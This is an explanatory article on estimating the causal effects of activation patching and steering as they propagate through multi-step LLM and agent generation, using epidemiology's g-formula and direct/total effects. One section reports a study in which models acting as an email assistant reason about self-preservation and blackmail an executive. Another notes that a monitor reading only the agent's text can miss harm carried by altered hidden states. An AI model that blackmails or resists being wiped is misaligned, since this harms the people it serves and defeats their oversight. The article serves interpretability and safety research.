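# Estimating the causal effects of internal interventions that propagate through multi-step generation

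## How a change at one decoding step reaches later tokens

An internal intervention changes the numbers inside a language model while it runs, without changing the prompt or the model's weights. Researchers intervene either to find out which part of the network produces a behaviour or to steer it. The effect is fairly simple to determine if the model produces one word and stops, but models usually write much more, often thousands of words. AI agents (models that also call tools, such as a database or a web browser) then act on what they have written. An early change may alter one word, which alters the next few, and a hundred words later the agent may call a different tool and get a different answer back.

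"The effect" of the change can mean several things. The total effect is the difference in outcome when everything after the change is free to respond to it. The direct effect is the difference that remains when the later words or actions stay as they were. The blip effect, a term from biostatistics, is the effect of intervening at one step, given what has happened so far and a stated rule for every later step. These effects can differ considerably for the same change to the same model. Statisticians met a similar ambiguity decades ago in medicine, where a drug given in March changes the condition of the patient the doctor treats in June, and many of their methods apply here. Using those methods requires first knowing the routes by which the change affects later steps.

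### The generation loop

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Nearly all current models are transformers, that is, stacks of a few dozen similar layers. At each token position the model carries a long list of numbers up through the stack, the residual stream, and each layer adds two things to it. An attention block adds information gathered from this and earlier positions. A small network called an MLP then adds the result of a computation on this position alone. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, write one layer as

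h̃ᵢ = hᵢ + Attn(h₁, …, hᵢ), then hᵢ′ = h̃ᵢ + MLP(h̃ᵢ),

where hᵢ is the residual stream at position i on its way into the layer and hᵢ′ is the same stream on its way out. The plus signs matter: whatever enters the stream at one layer is still there further up, unless a later layer cancels it.

In attention, the model multiplies the residual stream at each position j by fixed matrices to get a key kⱼ and a value vⱼ. The current position also has a query q. Position j receives a weight proportional to exp(q·kⱼ/√d), where d is the number of entries in a key, and the output is the weighted average of the values. A position cannot attend to later positions, so later text cannot influence earlier text.

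After the final layer, the model turns the stream at the last position into one score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. That completes one decoding step. A sampler then draws one token from the distribution and appends it to the text, and the next step begins. Some experimenters avoid the randomness by always taking the most likely token (greedy decoding), as *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation* (2025) does to compare steered and original text. If an intervention raises a token's probability from 0.2 to 0.4 and another token is still more likely, sampling produces the token twice as often, but greedy decoding shows no change.

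The keys and values of past positions do not change once computed, so the model stores them in a key-value cache instead of recomputing them at every step. The cache makes generation more efficient, as *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues, 2025) describes, but it also has a causal role, because the only things a later step receives from an earlier one are the sampled token and the cache entries.

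An agent adds an outer loop in which the model writes a tool call, the tool runs, and the model reads the result as more text. *Knowing When to Intervene* (Sawarni, Xing and colleagues, 2026) describes this loop in notation familiar to statisticians, with a task X, the information observed at each possible point of intervention, an indicator for whether anyone intervened there, and a final outcome Y such as success or a safety violation. The interventions in its experiments are reviews of proposed tool calls and adversarial feedback messages. These do not change the activations, but the effects of an activation change would have to pass through the same loop. An intervention can even change the loop's length, since an agent may make more or fewer tool calls after one fails a review.

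### Patching and steering

An activation is any intermediate result inside the network. The hidden state is the activation that a whole layer outputs at one position, as *Beyond tokens* (2026) defines the term. Researchers intervene on activations in two main ways.

Activation patching copies an activation from one run into another. *PatchLens* (2026) explains it with an example. The first pass runs "The Eiffel Tower is in", which the model completes with "Paris", and the experimenter saves the activations. The second pass runs "The Colosseum is in", which the model completes with "Rome". The third pass runs the Colosseum prompt again, but replaces the activation at one layer and position with the one saved from the Eiffel Tower run. If the output moves towards "Paris", that activation carried the information that distinguishes the two prompts. Researchers then repeat the third pass at other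 layers and positions. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, recommend measuring the effect by a logit difference, here the logit of "Paris" minus that of "Rome", because it changes roughly in proportion to what each component adds to the residual stream.

Steering adds a direction to the activations instead of replacing them. In its simplest form, it changes an activation h to h + c·s, where s is a steering vector and c sets the strength. Researchers usually compute s by running the model on examples with and without the desired behaviour and taking the difference between the average activations. Many methods add s at every generation step, while others add it only once or for a few tokens. From here on, "patch" means any change that replaces activations or adds to them at chosen layers and positions.

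### Following one patch

Suppose a researcher patches the hidden state that comes out of layer l at position t. Layers 1 to l have already finished their work there, so nothing in them changes. Layer l+1 receives the altered stream and passes its altered output upwards, and by the end of the pass the patch has done two things. It has changed the probabilities for the next token. It has also changed the keys and values that layers l+1 and above store for position t. (A patch at the very top of the stack does only the first of these, because no layer remains to store anything.)

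Suppose the sampler draws the same next token that it would have drawn without the patch, so the visible text is identical. In the next pass, the first l layers exactly repeat the computation of the unpatched run, because they start from the same token and read only unchanged cache entries. At layer l+1, attention reads the altered key and value at position t. This changes the stream at position t+1 from that layer upwards, and so changes the entries that layers l+2 and above store for that position. The same thing happens at t+2 and every later position, so the part of the cache that differs between the two runs keeps growing, although nobody reading the transcript could tell. Belitsky and colleagues describe this spread as vertical, through the later layers, and horizontal, into future tokens.

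Each of these steps also has slightly different next-token probabilities, so the two runs are likely to draw different tokens eventually. A different token enters at the first layer and changes the activations of every layer at its position, including those below l. If the token is part of a tool call, the tool may return a different result, which also becomes part of the context. Tools receive only text, so an altered cache cannot affect the outside world until it has changed a token.

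After the first differing token, the caches of the two runs differ for two reasons: the later positions hold different words, and the patch changed the cached state at position t. In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, Berg and Kaiser (2026) separated these two causes. They steered a model while it wrote about one of two meaningless "zones", switched the steering off, and asked it to choose a zone. Then they rebuilt the cache by running the same transcript through the model without steering, which kept the words but removed the steering's direct effect on the cache. Any preference the model shows with the rebuilt cache must come from the words, a route Berg and Kaiser call the text channel. The difference in preference between the original cache and the rebuilt one gives the hidden-state channel.

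There is good evidence that a brief change can have lasting effects. Zhu and Zhu tested steering that starts at the final token of the prompt and stops after a short span. Across four models and five tasks, steering even a single token often kept much of the control that steering at every step gives. Brief steering also influenced the format of final answers that the model wrote only after a stretch of reasoning. These results don't show whether the effect reached later tokens through the key-value cache or through the generated text, since the steered model could write different words from the first token on. Belitsky and colleagues tested the cache more directly. They left the residual stream alone and added vectors to the stored keys and values at one position, once, after the model had processed the prompt. With greedy decoding, this raised the accuracy of Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model,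 from 74.3 to 79.3 per cent on the science questions of ARC-Challenge, and lowered it from 68.5 to 67.2 per cent on the arithmetic problems of GSM8K. An edit confined to the cache is therefore enough to change what a model goes on to write.

### Potential outcomes and treatments that vary over time

Statisticians define an effect by comparing the outcomes the same unit would have under two conditions. For a single patch, let Y(1) be the outcome of a rollout (one complete continuation, including tool results) with the patch, and Y(0) the outcome without it. These are called potential outcomes, an idea introduced by Jerzy Neyman in 1923 and developed by Donald Rubin in the 1970s. The average effect is E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)], where E is the average over rollouts. A researcher can run a language model under both conditions, whereas only one of the two outcomes can be observed for a patient, but the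 sampler's random draws complicate the comparison.

A second notation, the do-operator, describes interventions. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) applies it to transformers by treating the network's computation as a causal graph, in which each activation is a fixed function of those that feed into it. The intervention do(A = ã) replaces the function that computes activation A with the constant ã, then recomputes everything downstream. This differs from observing that A equals ã, because prompts on which A happens to be high tend to be unusual in other ways too, whereas the do-operator changes A and leaves the prompt as it was. The paper studies single forward passes, which are deterministic given the prompt. In a rollout, the sampler's random draws enter the graph as additional outside causes.

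A researcher who steers at many steps applies a sequence of treatments. With treatments at two times, each either on or off, every unit has four potential outcomes, Y(0,0), Y(0,1), Y(1,0) and Y(1,1), and each additional step doubles the number. A regime is a rule that determines the treatment at every step. Statisticians call it static if the treatments are fixed in advance, as in "steer at every token", and dynamic if they depend on what has happened so far, as in "steer whenever the agent proposes to delete a file".

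Dynamic treatment caused serious problems in epidemiology, and James Robins, a physician who had been testifying in workers' compensation cases, worked out why. According to Richardson and Rotnitzky (2014), in *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins*, lawyers regularly asked him whether chemicals at work had more probably than not caused a death, and the statistics of the day had no formal way to answer. His 1986 paper, *A new approach to causal inference in mortality studies*, considers workers with long exposure to a harmful substance. Sick workers tend to leave their jobs and to die sooner, so leaving predicts death. Leaving also ends the exposure. If the exposure itself makes people ill, then past exposure affects who leaves and therefore who is exposed further.

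An analyst who ignores employment status compares sick people who left early with healthy people who stayed, so the substance looks safer than it is. Adjusting for employment status, by comparing only workers who are alike in that respect, does not fix this. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* gives two reasons. First, the adjustment blocks the part of the effect that runs through illness and leaving. Second, it can create a spurious association between past exposure and death, because both the exposure and other causes of death influence employment status. Robins re-analysed the deaths in a cohort of copper smelter workers exposed to arsenic and found an adverse effect on lung cancer and on deaths from all causes that the standard methods had missed. Richardson and Rotnitzky note that the standard approach can also find an effect where the exposure harmed nobody.

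Later tokens play the same role as employment status. The patch affects them, they affect the outcome, and under a dynamic regime they determine whether the model is patched again. Comparing patched and unpatched rollouts only where the text is the same leaves out the part of the effect that runs through the text. The selection problem also arises, at least when the rollouts come from many different prompts. If a patch makes a model much more likely to write a certain word, the patched rollouts without that word will come disproportionately from prompts where the word was never likely, and those prompts may be safer for other reasons.

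### The g-formula

Robins's solution was to average over the intermediate variable in the right proportions instead of holding it constant. Let A₁ and A₂ be the treatments at two times, W something measured in between, and Y the outcome. In the example that Richardson and Rotnitzky use, the treatments are antiretroviral drugs for HIV, W is the patient's count of CD4 immune cells, and Y is survival. The g-formula for the average outcome under treatments a₁ and a₂ is

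E[Y(a₁, a₂)] = Σ_w E[Y | A₁ = a₁, W = w, A₂ = a₂] × P(W = w | A₁ = a₁).

For each possible cell count, the formula takes the average survival among patients who had that count and received both of the treatments in question. It weights each average by how often that count occurs after the first treatment, then adds up the results. The formula doesn't include the probability that doctors actually gave the second drug to patients with a given count, because the regime fixes whether patients receive it.

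The formula keeps the same form when there are more steps. Lin, McGrath and colleagues (2019), in *gfoRmula*, a software package for such analyses, write it as a sum over full histories. Each history contributes its average outcome, multiplied at each step by the probability of the next covariates given the past and by the probability that the regime assigns to the next treatment. The result is causal under three conditions. Given the recorded past, treatment must be unrelated to the potential outcomes (exchangeability). Every treatment that the regime calls for must have had some chance of occurring (positivity). The observed outcome of a unit that received the treatments in question must equal its potential outcome under those treatments (consistency).

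When doctors choose patients' treatments, exchangeability has to be assumed, because no data can confirm that the doctors' records contain everything that guided their decisions. An experimenter working with a language model decides when to patch and can randomize that decision. Sawarni and colleagues do this with their tool-call reviews, intervening with probability one half at every eligible point.

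A second advantage, specific to generated text, is that a language model's next-token probabilities are already the factors in the formula. Generating a rollout under a regime therefore draws one history from the distribution the formula defines, whereas Lin and colleagues have to fit statistical models of how cell counts evolve and then simulate from them. Only the tool results come from outside the language model, and the experimenter gets those by running the tools.

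For a single patch, with a = 1 if the researcher applies it and a = 0 if not, and with W now standing for the words that follow, the formula reads

E[Y(a)] = Σ_w E[Y | W = w, patch = a] × P(W = w | patch = a).

The patch appears in both the first and last factors. In the last factor, it changes which words the model writes, which is the text channel. In the first factor, it changes the outcome even when the words are the same. Since the patch leaves only the words and the hidden states changed, this second effect is the hidden-state channel.

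### Why one next token does not raise the question

Ordinary activation patching has no W, because the run ends before the sampler draws a token. The prompt is fixed, and the experimenter reads the logits for "Paris" and "Rome" at a single position. There is no later text to hold fixed or regenerate, and no later step that needs a rule, so the total, direct and blip effects are equal. Most of the literature on activation patching developed around this case. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026) notes that the standard methods intervene at "a single, static token position", and its own experiments on written-out reasoning still insert each activation at one position, right after "The answer is".

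Effects within a single pass are also complicated. McGrath and colleagues disabled attention layers in a 7-billion-parameter model and found that a later layer often compensated for part of the disabled layer's lost effect. They also distinguish total from direct effects, but they define a layer's direct effect as the part that reaches the output without passing through other layers. Across a rollout, the direct effect is instead the effect when later tokens are held fixed and activations in all layers can still change.

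### The risky-word example

A small hypothetical case puts W back. An agent is tidying a company's file server and writing out its plan as it goes. At position t it is about to write a word that could be risky, say "purge" where "archive" would do. Without any intervention it writes the risky word with probability 0.2. A patch at layer l and position t raises this to 0.7. The outcome is harmful if the agent later deletes files that the company needed, and the probability of that depends on the word and on the state of the cache:

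| | Cache unaltered | Cache altered by the patch |
|---|---|---|
| Risky word absent | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Risky word present | 0.5 | 0.9 |

The four probabilities average over everything the sampler and the tools might do afterwards. Unpatched rollouts always fall in the left column and patched ones in the right, whichever word the sampler draws. To move from the right column to the left with the words unchanged, the experimenter runs the transcript through the model again without the patch, as Berg and Kaiser did.

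## The case for measuring the total effect

The owner of the file server mainly wants to know whether the patch makes the agent delete more of the files the company needs. The plainest way to find out is to apply the patch, let the agent write, call its tools and read their results until it has finished, and then do the same without the patch, many times over. The difference between the two average outcomes is the total effect:

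TE = E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)].

In the risky-word example, the two averages are

E[Y(1)] = 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69

E[Y(0)] = 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.18,

so the total effect is 0.51. The patch adds 51 harmful rollouts in every hundred.

An experimenter can estimate the difference in harmful-outcome rates without knowing any of the numbers on the right-hand side, by counting the harmful outcomes in, say, 100 patched and 100 unpatched rollouts. The standard error is about 0.06 if the experimenter chooses to use fresh random draws for each set.

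The definition extends to steering at many steps. If Y(g) is the outcome under a regime g, the total effect of g is E[Y(g)] − E[Y(g₀)], where g₀ is the comparison regime, usually "never intervene". Under a dynamic regime such as "steer whenever the agent proposes to delete a file", the average includes rollouts in which the agent never proposes a deletion and so is never steered. These rollouts belong in the average because users would get them too.

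There are two main arguments for measuring the total effect. First, a deployed model regenerates everything after an intervention, so patched rollouts show a sample of what its users would see, as long as the prompts, sampler settings and tools match those in use. Second, comparing patched and unpatched runs requires no assumption about whether the patch works through the text, the cache or both. It also doesn't require constructing a state that neither run would reach, such as a patched cache paired with unpatched text.

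### Triggering reasoning at one decoding step

*Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (He, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) is a good demonstration of how much a single step can do. Chain-of-thought is reasoning that a model writes out before its answer, usually because the prompt asks for it. The researchers instead prompted for an immediate answer and tried to trigger the reasoning by intervening on the model's latent features.

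They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that re-expresses an activation as a long list of "features", most of them zero at any given token. On 1,000 training questions from GSM8K they looked for features whose activity at the first decoding step differed most between a prompt that asks for reasoning and one that asks for a direct answer. They then steered each candidate alone and kept the ones that consistently helped. In the main experiment they raised the chosen features (one in the Llama models, five in Qwen, ten in Gemma) at the first decoding step only, and let the model generate the rest untouched. These are the accuracies on the GSM8K test questions, in per cent:

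| Model | Direct answer | Direct answer, steered once | Prompt asks for reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.5 | 73.3 | 79.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 46.7 | 88.8 | 96.1 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 7.9 | 60.6 | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 34.5 | 60.0 | 61.1 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 8.4 | 74.0 | 78.1 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 18.2 | 70.9 | 92.7 |

The total effect of one patch, the difference between the first two columns, ranges from 25 to 66 percentage points. This effect depends heavily on the task. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions where written reasoning doesn't reliably help these models, the same steering did little for most of them and lowered Gemma-3-4B's score from 30.8 to 21.7 per cent.

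He and colleagues then varied the step at which they intervened. Using Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, they still intervened only once per rollout, and accuracy fell as they moved the intervention to later tokens. With a single feature, accuracy dropped sharply after the first step and soon came close to the unsteered level, while with the top ten features it declined more gradually. They suggest that by the time of a late intervention, the model has often more or less settled on an answer.

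They also mention a simpler reason, which is that some direct answers are only about three tokens long. If a rollout ends at token three, steering at step ten never happens, and the rollout contributes an effect of exactly zero. The timing curve therefore mixes rollouts where late steering failed with rollouts where it never took place. Restricting the analysis to rollouts still running at step ten would be valid, because steering at that step cannot affect which rollouts reach it. But the result would then describe an unusual group of questions, those that the model answers at length when told to be brief.

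In the same paper, He and colleagues also tested a sustained intervention. They prompted Qwen3-4B to reason and suppressed 25 reasoning-related features throughout prompt processing and generation. Accuracy on GSM8K fell from 61.1 to 12.1 per cent, although the average answer grew from 421 to 479 tokens. A measure of whether the model still appeared to reason would have missed most of this loss of accuracy.

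### Moving a hidden state into another run

In *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026) also started from a prompt that forbids reasoning, but they replaced the activation instead of adding to it. They first let the model reason through a GSM8K question and saved the hidden states of every token it wrote. Then they ran the direct-answer prompt, replaced the hidden state at its last position with a saved state from the same layer, and let the model generate up to 400 tokens by greedy decoding.

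At least one patch led to the correct answer for 99.5 per cent of questions in Llama-3.1-8B and 99.7 per cent in Qwen2.5-7B, including questions where the original reasoning had gone wrong. These figures reflect the best result of a very large search, since patching a 150-token chain at half of Llama's 32 layers gives 2,400 attempts per question. The average over patches is a better guide to the effect of a single patch. In Llama, the average was 19.6 per cent correct for early layers, 31.4 for middle layers and 30.0 for late layers, compared with 8.7 per cent with no patch. The typical total effect is therefore positive, but closer to 20 percentage points than to the 90 implied by counting only the best patch for each question.

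Part of the effect has little to do with what the hidden state contains. When Mehrafarin and colleagues replaced patches that had worked with random vectors of the same length, 20.7 per cent still produced the correct answer. Perhaps almost any disturbance at that position can stop the model from defaulting to a short answer.

What the model wrote after each patch helps to explain which patches worked. States from the first quarter of the reasoning led to full written-out reasoning in 21.9 per cent of cases, and 67.1 per cent of those outputs were correct. States from the last quarter did so in only 9.8 per cent of cases and more often produced a bare number, which was usually wrong. The advantage of early states depended on the token limit. With a generous limit, the single best location in the first quarter recovered 71 to 80 per cent of questions, while the best location in any later quarter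 recovered at most 24 per cent. With a limit below 25 tokens, the last quarter recovered the most questions, although only after a search over 50 or more locations. An experimenter who read the answer immediately after the patch would therefore have drawn nearly the opposite conclusion about which hidden states matter.

### Closed-loop ablation in repeated games

Regenerating everything takes more work when several agents respond to each other, but the reasons for doing it are also stronger. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) had pairs of agents play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Before every round, the agents exchanged one non-binding sentence. The outcome was switching, the share of rounds in which an agent changed its action from the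 round before.

The researchers averaged the model's activations after messages about mutual benefit and after messages about self-interest, and took the difference as a direction d (scaled to length one). They balanced the averages so that the partner's last move could not explain the difference. Then they removed that direction from the activation h at one layer every time an agent chose an action:

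h′ = h − (h·d)d.

They did not intervene on message-writing, and they replayed the whole game, so every altered action entered the history that both agents read afterwards. For each layer, they ran 60 such games and paired each with an unaltered game that had the same framing and random seed.

In Qwen2.5-7B, removing the direction had no significant effect up to layer 18 of 28, but removing it at layer 22 raised switching between actions from 6 to 70 per cent. The agents were not playing at random, since the model put nearly all its probability on one action in each round. That action kept changing from round to round, which a test of a single round would have missed.

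The study also ran a one-step test, adding the direction to a single prompt and recording how far the logits of the two actions moved apart. In Qwen this shift was almost the same at layers 18 and 20 (0.099 and 0.098 per unit added, after subtracting the shift from a random direction). Across whole games, however, removing the direction raised switching by 1.6 points at layer 18 (indistinguishable from zero) and by 9.9 points at layer 20. The difference was larger in Falcon3-7B, where the shifts were 0.030 and 0.035 but switching changed by −5 and +58 points. Adding a direction and removing it are different interventions, so the two tests need not agree exactly. The one-step shift peaked at the same layer as the effect on whole games in both models (22 in Qwen, 20 in Falcon), but it predicted the size of that effect poorly. In Qwen the shift was larger at layer 26 (0.130) than at layer 20,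 yet removing the direction at layer 26 had no significant effect on switching.

Lorè and colleagues acknowledge that they did not replay any games with a random direction removed. The 64-point rise at layer 22 is a sound estimate of the effect of removing this direction, but without that comparison it can't establish that the rise is due to the direction's connection to the messages.

### The same estimand for sentences

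Researchers can ask the same question about a sentence in the model's reasoning. They either keep the sentence or let the model write another, then regenerate the rest, so the treatment is a change to text rather than activations. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) did this for a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model on ten hard mathematics questions that it solved between a quarter and three quarters of the time. They took one correct and one incorrect solution to each question, averaging 144 sentences. For each sentence S, they sampled 100 rollouts that continue after S and 100 that start just before it, so that the model writes a new sentence T in its place. From the second set, they kept only the rollouts in which T differed in meaning from S.

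They compared the two sets by the distribution of final answers. If P(a) is the probability of answer a without S and Q(a) the probability with it, their measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence

D(P‖Q) = Σ_a P(a) log[P(a)/Q(a)],

which is zero if the distributions match and grows as they part. Unlike a difference in averages it has no sign, so it shows how much a sentence changes the answers but not whether it makes them better. Apart from that the estimand is the same, and Bogdan and colleagues themselves call it a total effect.

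Earlier work had usually interrupted the model after each sentence and forced it to answer. Bogdan and colleagues tried both this method and regenerating rollouts, and got different rankings. Sentences that carry out a calculation looked most important with forced answers, while sentences that set a plan or express doubt about the work so far looked most important with regenerated rollouts. The calculations produce the answer, but an earlier plan has often made them nearly inevitable by the time the model reaches them.

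One of their questions asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Each base-16 digit takes four binary digits, which suggests 20, and the model initially works towards that answer. But the first 6 is 110 in binary, which has only three digits, so the correct answer is 19. Sentence 13 introduces a plan to convert the number to decimal first, and the share of rollouts that end correctly jumps. Forcing an answer at that point detects none of this change, because the model has not yet done the conversion.

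### When removed content comes back

A large total effect is fairly easy to interpret, but a small one is ambiguous. The change may have been irrelevant, or the model may have undone it in later steps. Suppose that an agent's plan contains the word "purge", and that the agent does harm with probability 0.5 if the word appears anywhere in the plan and 0.1 if it never does. A patch reliably removes the word where it first occurs. If the agent writes it again later in nine rollouts out of ten, the rate of harm falls only from 0.5 to 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.46. The total effect is −0.04, whereas keeping the word out of the whole plan would have had an effect of −0.40.

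In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) introduced a measure for this, again in text, called resilience. After redrawing a sentence, they search the new continuation for the sentence closest in meaning to the original. If the match is close enough, they redraw from there, and they repeat this until the content no longer reappears. The resilience score is the number of rounds the content survives. They then measure the content's effect on the outcome using only rollouts in which it never returns.

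Their main test was a scenario in which a model, acting as a company's email assistant, learns that an executive is about to wipe it and is having an affair. They took 20 chains of reasoning that end in blackmail from each of four models. By the ordinary resampling measure, all kinds of sentence looked about equally important, but the new measure separated them. Statements about self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival", disappeared after about one to four rounds, and removing them hardly changed the outcome (a divergence of 0.001 to 0.003). Sentences that plan the blackmail were harder to remove, and removing them changed the outcome more. Macar and colleagues take this as a sign, though not a definitive one, that the talk of survival is mostly rationalisation.

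The result for self-preservation is more convincing than the one for planning. Selecting rollouts in which a plan to blackmail never appears conditions on something that happens after the intervention, the same mistake that misled the studies of exposed workers. These rollouts may come disproportionately from chains that were already likely to end in a harmless reply. A cleaner estimand would be the total effect of a dynamic regime that redraws any sentence reintroducing the content, averaged over every rollout the regime produces. The redrawing procedure comes close to this, but the published formula conditions on the content's absence.

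Models can also recover from changes to their activations. In one case from *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026), researchers asked Llama-3.3-70B about probability while steering it towards the unrelated topic of body positions. They report that models sometimes correct themselves partway through a steered answer and return to the question. The total effect of the steering, averaged over whole answers, would include both the digression and the recovery.

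A patch may also alter information that concerns only the next few words. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (Han, Kim and Jeon, 2026) trained small classifiers on hidden states just before a model mentioned a wrong candidate in its reasoning. In Qwen3.5-4B on a synthetic task, the classifiers identified the candidate about to appear 97 per cent of the time and the eventual answer 22 per cent of the time, compared with 19 per cent for guessing. On another task, with another model and a different type of classifier, the eventual answer was easier to identify than the upcoming candidate. The study involved no intervention, so this is evidence about what hidden states contain, but it suggests that a patch at such a point could change the next candidate named without changing the final answer.

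Finally, an influence can be spread across many sentences. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong answer, and selected chains of reasoning that followed the hint without mentioning it. They put increasingly long opening sections of these chains into a prompt without the hint and let the model finish. The share of hinted answers generally rose gradually, with no single sentence responsible. Each sentence would therefore have a small total effect on its own, even though together they could decide the answer.

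The total effect also depends on which replacement sentence is used. In the blackmail scenario, Macar and colleagues inserted sentences expressing doubt or ethical concern. Sentences that were handwritten or borrowed from other chains changed the rate of blackmail very little. Sentences with the same meaning that the model had produced at that point had much larger effects, in some cases eliminating blackmail. A small total effect from one handwritten or borrowed sentence is therefore weak evidence that the idea it expresses is unimportant.

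### The objection about mechanism

The main objection to the total effect is that it shows that an intervention changed the outcome but not how. In the risky-word example, a second patch could leave the probability of the risky word at 0.2 but make the agent do harm in 69 per cent of rollouts whichever word it writes. Its total effect would be 0.69 − 0.18 = 0.51, the same as the first patch's. But the risky word would appear in 91 per cent of the harmful rollouts with the first patch and only 20 per cent with the second. A monitor that flags the word would therefore catch most of the harm with the first patch but miss most of it with the second.

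Published results leave the same kind of gap. He and colleagues report accuracy figures for steering Llama-3.1-8B that fit two explanations. Steering at the first step changed the model's most likely first token from something like a dollar sign or a number to "Let", as in "Let's work this out". They interpret the steering as switching on a hidden reasoning mode. But perhaps any model that has just written "Let" goes on to reason, in which case the steering did little beyond choosing one word.

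Total effects can also rank causes differently from measures of more immediate links. Bogdan and colleagues estimated direct effects between sentences by blocking all attention to one sentence and measuring the change in the model's predictions for the existing later text. In 19 of 20 solutions, these estimates correlated positively with the effects measured from regenerated rollouts, but the correlation averaged only 0.20. The two methods measure different things, though sampling noise also accounts for some of the disagreement, and the unnatural state created by blocking attention may contribute too.

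A related weakness is that a total effect is specific to the whole system in which it was measured. It may change if the token limit, the tools or the other agent changes, and the original experiment doesn't show by how much. Researchers might be able to predict the new value if they knew the mechanism, but otherwise they have to measure it again.

Many decisions don't depend on the mechanism. A developer choosing between two steering vectors wants the one that gives better answers, and the GSM8K results above are enough to make that choice. Developers can also decide at which step to intervene, or whether suppressing a feature does too much damage to be worthwhile, without knowing the mechanism. Medicine largely works this way, and regulators have approved many drugs based on randomised trials while researchers still disagreed about how the drugs worked. For the file-server agent, 0.51 is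 reason enough not to ship the patch, but it doesn't help decide whether a monitor that reads only the agent's text would make the patched agent safe.

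## The case for holding the later text fixed

Suppose the company adds a filter that makes the file-server agent write "archive" whenever it is about to write "purge". The patched and unpatched agents then write the same word at position t, so any remaining difference between them comes from the altered hidden state. In the risky-word table, the harm rate with the filter is 0.2 for the patched agent and 0.1 for the unpatched one. The filter cuts the effect of the patch from 0.51 to 0.10, but the patched agent still does harm twice as often.

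The difference that remains when the later text is held fixed is a direct effect of the patch. To measure it, a researcher patches the model and supplies the later tokens instead of sampling them, a technique known as teacher forcing. The model still computes next-token probabilities at every position, but its next input is the supplied token regardless of those probabilities.

### Controlled and natural direct effects

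There are two common versions of the direct effect, which differ in where the supplied text comes from. Let Y(a, w) be the outcome with the patch on (a = 1) or off (a = 0) and the later text set to w. The controlled direct effect uses a text that the researcher chooses:

CDE(w) = E[Y(1, w)] − E[Y(0, w)].

In the example, the effect is 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 if the researcher keeps the risky word out and 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 if they put it in. The two values are equally correct. The company with the filter needs the first, and a company whose templates always say "purge" needs the second.

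The natural direct effect uses the text that the model would have written without the patch. If W(0) is that text,

NDE = E[Y(1, W(0))] − E[Y(0, W(0))].

The unpatched agent writes the risky word with probability 0.2, so the natural direct effect is 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.16. This is the harm the patch would add if it altered the hidden state but did not affect the choice of word. The other 0.35 of the total effect requires a change of wording, although part of it comes from the interaction between the new word and the altered cache. In *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, Mahale (2026) applies the natural direct effect to an agent's steps. He credits its formal definition to Judea Pearl and the underlying idea to Robins and Sander Greenland.

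In this example, the researcher fixes only one word, and the agent still writes the rest of its plan and calls its tools. If the researcher fixed every later token, including the tool calls, the agent would delete the same files in both runs, and the direct effect on harm would be zero whatever the patch did. Studies that fix a whole reply therefore need an outcome other than the reply itself, usually the probability that the model assigns to that reply.

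Holding the prompt and the later text fixed removes sampling noise. One forward pass with the patch and one without it give the patch's effect on the probability of every token in the text. If a patch raises a token's probability from 0.500 to 0.501, those two passes are enough to show it. An experimenter who counted sampled tokens instead would need about two million rollouts in each condition to get a standard error half the size of the effect. The effect still varies between prompts and texts, so an average over many of them has a margin of error.

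Fixing the text also isolates the hidden-state channel, because the two runs can no longer differ in their words.

### The Hydra Effect and what followed

Researchers had already faced the choice between total and direct effects within a single forward pass. In 2023, McGrath and colleagues defined both for a layer whose output Z they replaced with a value z̃ from another prompt:

TE = Y(u | do(Z = z̃)) − Y(u)

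DE = Y(u | do(Z = z̃, M = m(u))) − Y(u).

Here u is the prompt, Y is the logit of the model's top-ranked token, and M is the outputs of all the other layers. The second formula holds M at m(u), its value in the undisturbed run. This has the same form as the natural direct effect above, with layers in place of later tokens. It is also easy to calculate, because the residual stream is a sum and a researcher can therefore convert one layer's output directly into logits if the scale of the final normalisation stays fixed.

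On 1,209 factual prompts, McGrath and colleagues found that replacing a layer's output had a smaller total effect than direct effect for most prompts and layers, although one would expect the total effect to be at least as large because the replacement removes the layer's own contribution and may also disrupt later layers. This happened partly because later attention layers compensated for a disabled one, which they named the Hydra effect, and partly because late MLP layers, which normally lower the leading token's logit, lowered it less. At middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit, so a layer that directly contributed 1 logit would have a total effect of only about 0.3. A researcher who ranked layers by total effect could therefore overlook some that the intact model was using.

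Later work complicates this argument for direct effects. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) traced part of the repair to the final normalisation, which rescales the whole residual stream and can amplify what remains after a head is removed. The repair was also so noisy that its ratio to the direct effect was often meaningless.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, question whether "repair" is the right word. They studied four models judging statements true or false, in which one or two neurons carried about half of the verdict. Instead of deleting those neurons' signal, they turned it down gradually, through neutral, to the value it takes for the opposite verdict. A backup that switches on after damage should stay flat for a while and then jump. But 68 of the 81 later components they tested responded roughly in a straight line, and 52 of these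 opposed the signal. On this account, the opposition is already there in the intact model, and it shrinks as the signal shrinks. (The proportion of opposing components may not be typical, because the researchers picked components that write words related to truth and falsity.)

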